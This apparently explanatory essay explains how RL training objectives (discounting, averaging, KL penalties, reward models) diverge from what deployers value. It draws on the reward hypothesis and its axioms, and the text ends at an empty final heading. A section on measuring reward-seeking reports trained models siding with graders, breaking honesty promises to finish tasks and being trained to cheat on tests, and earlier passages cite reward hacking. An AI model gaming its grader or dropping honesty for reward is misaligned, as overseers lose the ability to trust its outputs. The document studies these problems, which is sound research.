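# Mismatches between the mathematical objective in training and what deployers value

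## How a training objective stands in for what a deployer wants

Engineers train an AI system by adjusting its numerical parameters to make the value of a formula, called the training objective, as high or as low as they can. The organisation that later runs the system has its own standard for how well it works, called the deployer's criterion, which usually nobody has expressed mathematically. A mismatch exists when the two rank systems differently, so that system A scores better than system B on the training objective but the deployer prefers B.

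Training objectives are simplified because a computer has to evaluate them millions of times and calculate which way to adjust each parameter. Engineers commonly make five simplifications. They give later rewards less weight, cut episodes of behaviour short, maximise an average, merge the preferences of people who disagree into one score, and compute losses one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). There are good reasons for all five, but any of them can make the objective differ from what the deployer wants, even when every individual judgement used in it is correct.

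### The training pipeline

A large language model goes through several stages of training, with a different objective at each. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the quantity that pretraining maximises as

$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

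where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the body of text, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The sum goes up when the model gives high probability to whatever token really came next. Since the text itself supplies the right answer at every position, nobody has to judge anything, and developers can run this stage on much of the internet.

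A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with state governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages of training, called post-training, answers in two sentences and stops. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same next-token sum but computes it over the answers in a set of example conversations.

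Developers then train on judgements about whole responses. In reward modelling, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a second model that scores responses, giving higher scores to the kind people preferred. (The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes a specific relationship between the gap in two responses' scores and the probability that people prefer one of them.) Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model against those scores. Researchers call the language model at this stage a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. The policy produces sample responses, or rollouts, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) runs the same loop but replaces the reward model with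 an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

The mix of training methods has changed a lot since 2022. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of that year used roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million examples, about a million preference pairs, and a small stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 put large-scale RLVR near the start, then went back to supervised fine-tuning on around 800,000 filtered samples, then did more reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward. Leading models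 in 2026 go through many such rounds. The deployed model is therefore the product of several objectives applied in sequence, and a fault in its behaviour could come from any of them.

### The generic objective and its conveniences

Most reinforcement learning, including RLHF and RLVR, fits one template. Lambert gives its two halves separately; joined together they read

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T \,\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

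An episode is a stretch of behaviour lasting $T$ steps. At each step $t$, the policy $\pi$ is in a situation $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. The expected value $\mathbb{E}$ is the return averaged over every trajectory $\tau$ (sequence of situations and actions) that the policy might produce, weighted by probability. The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

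Nearly every symbol in that line is there partly because it makes the computation possible.

Take the average first. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show what it buys. Write the objective without its penalty as $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of a trajectory and $R(\tau)$ its return. To improve the policy, engineers need the gradient of $J$, the direction in which to move the parameters, and no one can sum over all possible trajectories. But $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, so the gradient becomes

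$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

and this is itself an average, which engineers can estimate from a handful of rollouts. The terms that describe how the world responds drop out as well, because they do not depend on $\theta$, so nobody needs a model of the world. That is an excellent reason to maximise an average. It has nothing to do with whether the deployer cares about averages.

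Summing over steps is also convenient. Because the rewards are added, the value of a situation equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, so an algorithm can learn from single steps without waiting for the episode to finish. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. With a finite $T$, engineers can total the rewards and update the policy when the episode ends.

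The reward is a single number because the optimiser must rank any two rollouts to reinforce the better one. People disagree about which rollout is better, and a deployer usually has several conflicting aims. According to Yang and colleagues, current practice mostly combines helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity and accuracy in a fixed weighted sum.

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to an earlier model, which no deployer wants for its own sake. It protects abilities the model already has and limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward. Finally, a language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens. In the simplest version of the gradient above, the same return multiplies every term in that sum, whether or not that token mattered.

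Standard RLHF simplifies much of this. Each episode is one prompt and one response, the response has no influence on the next prompt, and engineers set $\gamma = 1$. The objective is then the average score of a single response, minus the penalty. Discounting and time limits are still relevant to chatbots, because this setup leaves out time completely, which is a stronger assumption than any particular value of $\gamma$.

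### A support assistant

Suppose a company deploys an AI assistant to answer customers' technical questions. The company wants problems to stay solved, meaning that the customer does not come back with the same fault within 30 days. It also wants serious harm, such as instructions that wipe a customer's files, to happen in fewer than one conversation in a million.

A developer trains the assistant with RLHF, and raters score each reply after reading it. Clarity, politeness and the apparent correctness of the steps enter the objective through those scores. If the developer extends the episode to the whole conversation, the objective also includes whether the customer reports success. It has no term for the state of the customer's machine on day 30, because the episode ended weeks earlier. An assistant that repairs faults and one that only suppresses the symptoms for a few days can therefore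 get the same return. Adjusting the discount factor $\gamma$ cannot separate them, because it only reweights terms already in the sum.

The second wish, a limit on the probability of serious harm, is harder to express in the objective. A probability is a kind of average, so the objective can include harm: give 1 point for a solved problem and subtract, say, 100 for a serious harm. Suppose policy A solves 80.0% of problems and causes harm once in a million conversations, for an average of 0.7999. Policy B solves 80.2% and causes harm ten times in a million, for an average of 0.8010. Training favors B because its average is higher, but the company would reject it, having set a limit on harm rather than agreed to accept more harm in return for more solved problems. A penalty above about 222 would reverse this ranking, but the developer has to guess the penalty in advance, and a more harmful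 policy could still score higher than A if it solved enough additional problems. A training run of 100,000 conversations also has only about a one in ten chance of containing a one-in-a-million event, so in most runs the penalty has no effect on the gradient, whatever its size.

### Wrong scores and wrong combinations

Nobody scored an outcome wrongly in either of those cases. The fault they show can occur even with perfect raters, and it is the one that matters for the five simplifications. It is easy to confuse with a much better-known fault, in which the individual scores are wrong.

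Wrong scores produce what researchers call reward hacking. Yang and colleagues retell the standard example, a boat-racing game in which the trained system circled a small area, repeatedly collecting the same items, and never finished the race. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes a search agent whose reward gave partial credit for near-miss answers. The reward held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a reward based only on a checklist of points to cover raised coverage sharply, but the factual grounding of the answers collapsed. Both are failures of the score itself, because someone looking at a single rollout could have seen that it deserved a lower score.

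Perfect scoring would fix some of these mismatches but not others. In the boat race, circling would no longer be rewarded if a judge scored every lap correctly. The support assistant could still favour repairs that last only a few days, even with perfect raters.

Some cases involve both faults. Yang and colleagues describe work by Cheng and others on process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. The usual practice values a step by the sum of the rewards that follow it, and policies learned to exploit this. Cheng and others replaced the sum with the minimum of the future rewards, so that many mediocre steps could no longer make up for a bad one, and this removed much of the hacking. Process reward models do make mistakes, so this is not a clean example, but the fix changed how the scores are combined.

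The distinction between a bad reward and other mismatches also depends on what counts as a correct score. If the correct score for a reply is its full effect on day 30, every mismatch can be described as a bad reward. This section uses a narrower definition, under which a score is correct if it accurately measures what happened at that step. Shen and colleagues instead separate failures in how trajectories enter the update from failures in how rewards weight it. Their scheme is good for debugging, but it takes the form $\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$ as given, so a team could sample and score perfectly and still maximise a quantity its deployer does not want.

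### Lambert and Calandra on "objective mismatch"

This family of problems is called objective mismatch, a term from model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns to predict how its environment will respond and then plans with those predictions. Engineers trained the predictor for accuracy and hoped for good performance on the task, but a more accurate predictor did not necessarily give a better controller. Lambert, Calandra and two co-authors named the problem in 2020.

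*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) applied the idea to RLHF. RLHF has three parts, one more than the older setting: the reward model, the policy, and the evaluations people use to judge the finished system. Engineers optimise or design each part separately and assume that all three improve together. This assumption can fail between any two of the three.

Over-optimisation happens in the link between reward model and policy training. Practitioners commonly assume that the model is improving as long as the reward is rising, and teams use computing power to search for stable runs in which it does. Lambert and Calandra object that a reward model whose score is easy to raise need not track quality. The link between reward model and evaluation is the least studied. Reward models typically agreed with held-out human choices only 60–75% of the time, and nobody knew how much of the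 disagreement was noise. They think the link between policy training and evaluation contributes least to the problem, but the symptoms are easiest to see there, when the reward rises while a benchmark score falls.

They also note that pretraining has its own mismatch, because evaluators judge entire outputs while the loss scores single tokens. They consider this mismatch less dangerous, since few people read next-token loss as a direct measure of how good an assistant is, whereas people do read reward that way. DPO merges the reward model and the policy, which removes the interface between them but does not solve the problems with preference data and evaluation.

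*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper with no new experiments. Its notion of mismatch covers both wrong scores and wrong combinations. Its examples from released products are a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process and a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI described as having "cases of laziness". The paper does not show which part of training caused these failures.

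### What later work has measured

Since then, several groups have tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. The results depend heavily on how accuracy was measured and what the reward model is used for.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared nine top reward models by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model in an otherwise identical DPO pipeline. Real users then cast 12,190 blind votes on the results. Five of the trained models scored above the starting model, and four, including the one trained with the largest reward model, scored slightly below it. The paper's best measures of reward-model quality correlated at about 0.77 with the users' votes. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with those votes.

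*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor benchmark that predicted how well reward models would select answers better than how well they would train policies. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 ready-made answers. When 17 reward models were used for reinforcement learning, the scores identified the poor ones, but everything from decent to good gave about the same result. Some top-scoring reward models trained bad policies because they were built from a different base model than the policy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also used 17 reward models and compared two multilingual benchmarks. Scores on one explained less than a tenth of the variation in policy quality, while scores on the other explained more than 60%.

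Training against a more accurate AI judge can produce a worse policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies against two kinds of AI judge. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size, but judges that answered directly produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. With one reasoning judge, the policy's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 as training continued. The ratings came from a third, larger AI judge, not from people, so "better" here means only that this judge rated the policy higher.

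Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They changed only the format of the judge's verdict, from true-or-false to a rating out of 10. With the stronger of their two judges, the rating format lowered accuracy in all four settings they checked, yet it trained better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties, which matters because the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), learns from differences between responses to the same prompt and learns nothing when they all receive the same score. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that a reward model's usefulness in training depends on the spread of its scores as well as its accuracy.

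A judge's reasons for its verdicts seem to matter as well as its accuracy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with nearly equal benchmark scores, 74.1 and 74.7 on one test. Reward rose steadily under both, but one of the two policies collapsed. The judge used to train that policy had given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts on that test, compared with 40% for the other judge. An example of an unsound reason is preferring a kind reply because it contained bullet points.

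A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of a better system. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model trained on scores alone was over-optimised within 200 steps, and again within 200 steps after each correction. Almost all of these measurements concern wrong scores, which are the main rival explanation for mismatches that might otherwise be attributed to the form of the objective.

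### Grades of evidence and the attribution test

Three labels help to distinguish the kinds of evidence and argument behind claims about mismatched objectives. A deployment failure is harmful or unwanted behaviour in a released system that someone has traced, at least in part, to the objective. A controlled training result comes from an experiment that changes one feature of the objective and measures the change in behaviour. A theoretical mismatch is a divergence that someone has proved or argued for but nobody has yet observed in a trained system.

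These labels describe how people know about a problem, not how bad it is. Deployment failures are realistic but the hardest to attribute, since companies rarely retrain a product with a single term in the objective changed to find out what went wrong. Controlled results have clear causes but often come from small models on narrow tasks.

Before attributing a failure to the training objective, an investigator has to rule out problems in the data, errors in the reward and poor optimisation.

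1. Everything except the objective stays fixed. Frick and colleagues did this for reward models, and *From Refuse to Richness* kept the starting model, prompts and sampling settings the same across its reward variants. An experiment on discounting or averaging needs the same discipline.
2. The individual scores hold up against an independent reference. If they do not, the failure may be ordinary reward hacking.
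3. The optimiser did its job. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a fault in which the software that generates rollouts and the software that computes updates disagree slightly about token probabilities. Uncorrected runs stalled at a reward near 0.74, while the successful corrections reached about 0.86. Anyone who saw only the stalled run might have blamed the formula.
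4. The measure of success is something other than the training reward, and the investigator picks it beforehand. The same work fixed held-out accuracy as the arbiter of every comparison before training began.

Suppose the support assistant's customers start coming back on day 12. The short training episode could be the cause, but so could example conversations that contained no lasting repairs, raters who mistook confident replies for correct ones, or training that stopped too soon. To test whether the short episode is responsible, the company would retrain from the same starting model with the same prompts and raters, add a term for whether the customer returned within 30 days, and check that training raised the new objective. If repeat visits then fell, the short episode was at least part of the cause. Each batch of feedback in this experiment takes a month to collect, which is also why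 the developer left the term out.

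## What must be true of a goal before expected reward can express it

The obvious reward, a point for each solved problem minus a fixed penalty for each harm, could not express the support company's limit on serious harm. A cleverer reward might have worked. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that some reward always will. His reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which goals this is true of.

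### Preferences and chance

The analysis starts from preferences and examines when numbers can represent them. A history is a finite record of what a system observed and did. The world and the policy both involve chance, so running a policy gives a probability distribution over histories. A goal is a ranking of such distributions. The notation $A \succsim B$ means that someone with the goal likes distribution $A$ at least as much as $B$. The ranking can belong to a designer who sees more than the system does. For example, the support company can see whether a customer came back, but the assistant cannot.

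In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four axioms that a ranking must satisfy before an average can represent it.

Completeness requires that every pair of options can be compared. Someone offered an apple or a banana satisfies the axiom by preferring one or being equally happy with either, but violates it by saying that the two cannot be compared.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no set of scores can give the preferred drink in every pair the higher score.

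Independence concerns gambles that share a part. For any third option $C$ and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ must hold exactly when

$$pA + (1-p)C \;\succsim\; pB + (1-p)C$$

Bowling and colleagues give the example of two coins with the same weighting. One gives an apple on heads, the other a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever the weighting, because both coins are equally likely to give chocolate.

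Continuity requires that if someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, there are some odds at which they would value a gamble between the apple and the chocolate exactly as much as the banana.

A ranking satisfies all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each history, such that the better distribution is always the one with the higher average utility.

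### A limit on harm that no reward reproduces

Suppose the support company ranks any assistant that causes fewer than one serious harm per million conversations above any that causes more. It ranks those within the limit by how many problems they solve. The company has three assistants and can split its traffic between two of them.

| Assistant | Problems solved | Serious harms per million |
|---|---|---|
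| Steady | 80% | 0 |
| Bold | 90% | 1.6 |
| Hands-off | 50% | 0 |
| Half Steady, half Hands-off | 65% | 0 |
| Half Bold, half Hands-off | 70% | 0.8 |

The company prefers Steady to Bold because Bold breaks the limit. But if half the traffic has to go to Hands-off, the mixture with Bold stays within the limit and solves more problems than the mixture with Steady, so the company prefers Bold for the other half. This violates independence, which requires that the shared half make no difference to the choice for the other half.

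Trying to reproduce both choices with a reward leads to a contradiction. Suppose a solved problem adds 1 to the reward and a serious harm subtracts $c$. Steady beats Bold only if $0.80 > 0.90 - 0.0000016c$, which requires $c$ to be above 62,500. The Bold mixture beats the Steady mixture only if $0.70 - 0.0000008c > 0.65$, which requires $c$ to be below 62,500. Scoring each conversation in finer detail would not help, because the limit applies to a rate, which a single conversation does not have.

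The same ranking violates continuity. The company ranks Steady first, Hands-off second and Bold last, so continuity requires some split of traffic between Steady and Bold to be exactly as good as Hands-off. As Bold's share grows from zero, the share of problems solved rises from 80%, and the split easily beats Hands-off. When Bold's share reaches 62.5%, harms reach one per million and the split drops below Hands-off without ever having equaled it.

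Bowling and colleagues construct similar violations from constrained decision problems, in which the aim is to maximise one expected sum while keeping another above a minimum. They cite work by Szepesvári showing that engineers cannot, in general, combine the objective and the constraint into a single reward.

A defender of expected reward can reply that the company's ranking is at fault. If every wiped disk is equally bad, each should carry the same penalty, and it is odd to reject Bold outright but welcome it for half the traffic. I think this reply works when the limit is only a rough way of saying that harm is very bad.

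The reply is weaker when the limit comes from outside, for example from a regulator or insurer that looks only at the overall rate, because splitting the traffic then does change what the company may do.

A company may treat a ban on harm as absolute by first minimising the chance of harm and counting solved problems only to break ties. Its preferences satisfy independence but violate continuity, because no number of solved problems makes up for even the smallest extra chance of harm.

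### Values that nobody will trade

Completeness fails when a deployer refuses to say how much of one value it would trade for another. For example, a company may refuse to say how many solved problems would make up for a breach of a customer's privacy. This differs from indifference, because a company that was indifferent between two assistants would choose one of them if it were slightly improved. A company that finds them incomparable may still decline to choose after the improvement.

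In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) make incomparability their main example of what the reward hypothesis leaves out. They borrow from the philosopher Ruth Chang the point that a stick cannot be "greater" than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. The same may be true of happiness and justice. Anyone who writes down a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest event, assumes that the goal satisfies all the axioms, and Abel and colleagues want researchers to ask each time whether it does. They advise staying open to other ways of stating goals, including constraints and logical conditions, without proposing to give up reward.

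Training usually combines aims in a fixed weighted sum, and the weights set how much of one aim to give up for more of another, even if the company deploying the model has left that question open.

### The fifth axiom and the order of events

The four axioms give a utility for whole histories. Reinforcement learning needs more than that, because it builds the total from rewards for single steps. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which supplies what is missing. Write $t \cdot A$ for event $t$ followed by whatever $A$ brings. The axiom requires that, for every event $t$ and all $A$ and $B$,

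$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

where $\sim$ means "exactly as good as" and $\gamma(t)$ is a number from 0 to 1. The meaning is easier to see after replacing each side with its utility and rearranging:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

Putting the same event before two futures multiplies the difference in their values by $\gamma(t)$. For example, a delayed train before either a beach weekend or a museum weekend may make the choice matter less, but it cannot reverse the preference between them.

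The Markov Reward Theorem says that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ for which average utility reproduces the ranking and

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

with the empty history worth zero. Applying the rule to three events gives $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)$. This is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount can vary from one event to the next.

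Many ordinary wishes break the fifth axiom. Suppose a customer's computer needs a complete reinstallation, which erases the disk. The company would rather the assistant left the machine alone unless there is a backup, in which case it would rather the assistant reinstalled. Making a backup therefore reverses the ranking of the two futures, which no $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 can do.

Goals about patterns across replies cause the same problem. Suppose the assistant may use British or American spelling, provided it uses the same one in both of its replies. A reward that scores each reply without reference to the other cannot express this goal. British–British would score higher than British–American only if British spelling earned more in the second reply, while American–American would score higher than American–British only if American spelling earned more there.

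The spelling rule has the same structure as an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a 2021 paper by Abel and others that Bowling and colleagues discuss. That example has two situations and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses a different action in each situation. The 2021 paper also treats goals as rankings of policies, and in its second kind of counterexample the ranking depends on what a policy would do in a situation it never reaches. Policies that differ only in that situation produce identical histories, so no reward can separate them. Bowling and colleagues set this case aside because their framework counts two policies as equal if they lead to the same histories. A deployer might reasonably disagree, because an assistant that would wipe a disk if a customer phrased a request a certain way is worse than one that would not, even if no customer has yet phrased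 it that way.

Engineers usually set one value of $\gamma$ for every step, but the theorem allows a different one for each event. In work that Bowling and colleagues build on, Pitis argued in 2019 that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference that people might consider rational, and gave conditions that justify a discount that depends on the situation and action. With $\gamma(t) = 1$ throughout, as in standard RLHF, the axiom becomes stricter. Given two equally likely histories, the deployer must be indifferent to which one an extra event delays, even if one is far better than the other.

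### Rewards with a memory

There is a simple way around the fifth axiom, which is to let the reward depend on everything that has happened so far. Define the reward for event $t$ after history $h$ as the change in utility that the event brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Adding up these rewards cancels every intermediate term and leaves the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty history. Any goal that satisfies the first four axioms therefore has a reward that expresses it, and Bowling and colleagues call the hypothesis trivially true in this form.

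A reward on complete histories can take far more memory than a Markov reward. If ten kinds of event can happen at each step, a Markov reward needs ten numbers, while a reward on complete 20-step histories may need $10^{20}$. Bowling and colleagues note that a system or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute such a reward. Often a summary of the history is enough. A reward that expresses the backup rule needs only a record of whether a backup exists, and follow-up work to the 2021 paper showed that adding suitable information to the situation resolves that paper's two-action example.

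Language model training already provides much of this memory, because a reward model normally reads the full prompt and response. Its score can therefore depend on whether spelling is consistent or whether a backup step comes too late. The difficulty lies in having people judge whole histories, and then fitting a reward to the few they have judged. Goals that span several conversations still need memory that single-reply training lacks.

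Even a reward with memory cannot express a limit on the probability of harm, because such a limit breaks the independence and continuity axioms, which a reward with memory still requires. A reward that covered the entire deployment could penalise the company for exceeding a certain number of actual harms, but that is a different goal from keeping the probability of harm below a limit.

### Whether a trained model pursues its reward

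These results concern which policy an objective ranks highest. Training may not produce that policy, because it starts from a particular model, reinforces some of what that model happens to do, and then stops. Even a policy that scores very well may not have a high score as its goal.

Turner made this argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the policy gradient, the return is a number that multiplies an update, and the policy need not receive it as an input or represent it. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an example originally from Turner's essay, in which a system has a rule like "if the trash detector fires near the centre of view, grab". Rewarding the system for collecting trash strengthens that rule, even though nothing in the rule refers to reward. *Physics of RL*, a blog post on how training shapes reasoning,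 gives the extreme case of a model that could earn full reward by memorising a table of good actions for every training environment.

Mismatched objectives can still do harm if Turner's argument is right. If the support assistant's training never measures whether a repair lasts, nothing reinforces lasting repairs, whatever the assistant's goals are. But the argument does change the prediction for new situations. An assistant with habits that once earned reward will keep to them, while one that pursues reward will do whatever it believes will score well, which could be something quite new.

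Training can also spread habits that no term in the objective refers to. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial policy trained by GRPO.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. The experimenters gave some actions a trait that did not affect reward and varied its correlation with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward function stayed the same. The trait could not spread if no available action had it.

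The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, tracked these changes closely. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. Suppose half of an assistant's rollouts contain an apology, and 60% of those succeed, against 40% of the rest. The covariance is $0.30 - 0.50 \times 0.50 = 0.05$ and average success is 0.50, so one round of copying rollouts in proportion to their success raises the share with apologies by 0.10, from 50% to 60%, even though nobody rewarded apologising itself.

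### Measuring reward-seeking

Pursuing reward could itself be a trait that spreads in this way. It is hard to detect, because a model that follows its developer's intentions and a model that follows the grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs, act alike whenever the scoring is right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell the two apart. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

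They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models behaved, so that the copies could not simply imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the style. If $p_1$ is the rate in the first copy, which read that the grader rewards the style, and $p_2$ is the rate in the second, their measure is

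$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

which is the difference between the logarithms of the two odds. A positive value means that the model sided with the grader.

The opposing preferences were essential. In early trials, the documents described only one party, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that EU law supposedly required, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law. When the documents described two parties in conflict, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please on a set of short Python tasks.

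Højmark and colleagues then tested saved checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, on average. Contests between other parties, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply become better at acting on anything they read, the gaps in those contests should have grown too.

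Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing and the leadership prefers honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Both early rates were well below that checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty, so the gap between conditions is better evidence than either rate alone. Separately, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

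This is strong evidence against any claim that trained models never act on beliefs about reward. It does not contradict Turner's narrower claim that high reward does not require such beliefs. The method also cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. The main experiments cover coding tasks and unreleased OpenAI checkpoints, though Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on a released model, Claude Fable 5. Its unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing its internal representation of the grader lowered its reward.

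*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason for the trend. Its mathematical model sorts rollouts into those that reason about reward and those that rely on skills specific to one environment. Both kinds can eventually reach full reward. If reasoning about reward has an advantage on average at the start, and carries over between environments at least as well as the specific skills do, adding more varied environments eventually makes it dominate. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more variety this takes. The post describes its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly does not help a model that reasons about reward.

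Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) makes such arguments more formal by introducing Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that defines measurable quantities for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They argue that developers need to know which pressures make misaligned traits more common before they can design interventions that address the cause.

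*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, so it does not overturn the o3 finding, but it is evidence against the idea that RLVR automatically produces reward-seeking. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show whether the variety of training explains the different results.

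## Discounting later rewards

Engineers usually choose the discount factor $\gamma$ to suit the learning algorithm. Few deployers would say that a success loses a fixed percentage of its value with every step needed to reach it. But $\gamma$ still affects which policy scores highest, and even a value very close to 1 can reverse the ranking of two policies.

### Why engineers discount

Some tasks have a discount built in. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) mentions interest on money and a robot that someone may switch off at any time. If the chance of a shutdown is $1-\gamma$ at every step, the robot is still running after $t$ steps with probability $\gamma^t$, so its discounted return is the total reward it can expect to collect before the shutdown. In that case $\gamma$ is the robot's actual chance of staying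 on at each step, so discounting by it causes no mismatch.

Most tasks have no inherent reason to value later rewards less, and engineers add the discount factor $\gamma$ for mathematical reasons, such as keeping total reward finite. Without discounting, a policy that earns 1 point per step forever and one that earns 2 both have an infinite total, so we cannot rank them by total reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their returns are 100 and 200.

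Discounting also helps learning to converge. Many algorithms estimate the value of each situation from the estimated value of the next one and repeat this until the estimates settle. When the algorithm can do the calculation exactly, each pass reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Reducing the error to 1% of its initial size therefore takes at most 44 passes at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 1$, the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink.

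The last reason for discounting is to reduce noise. A return that covers a longer period includes more chance events, and discounting gives the later ones less weight. Dewanto and Gallagher write that a lower $\gamma$ makes gradient estimates less variable but also biases them.

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is the usual measure of how far into the future rewards matter under a discounted objective. It equals the sum of all the weights, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, and is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. Rewards beyond that horizon still carry about 37% of the total weight, but those much further away almost vanish. A reward of 1 that arrives 1,000 steps later counts for about 0.00004.

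### A ranking that flips between 0.9999 and 0.9998

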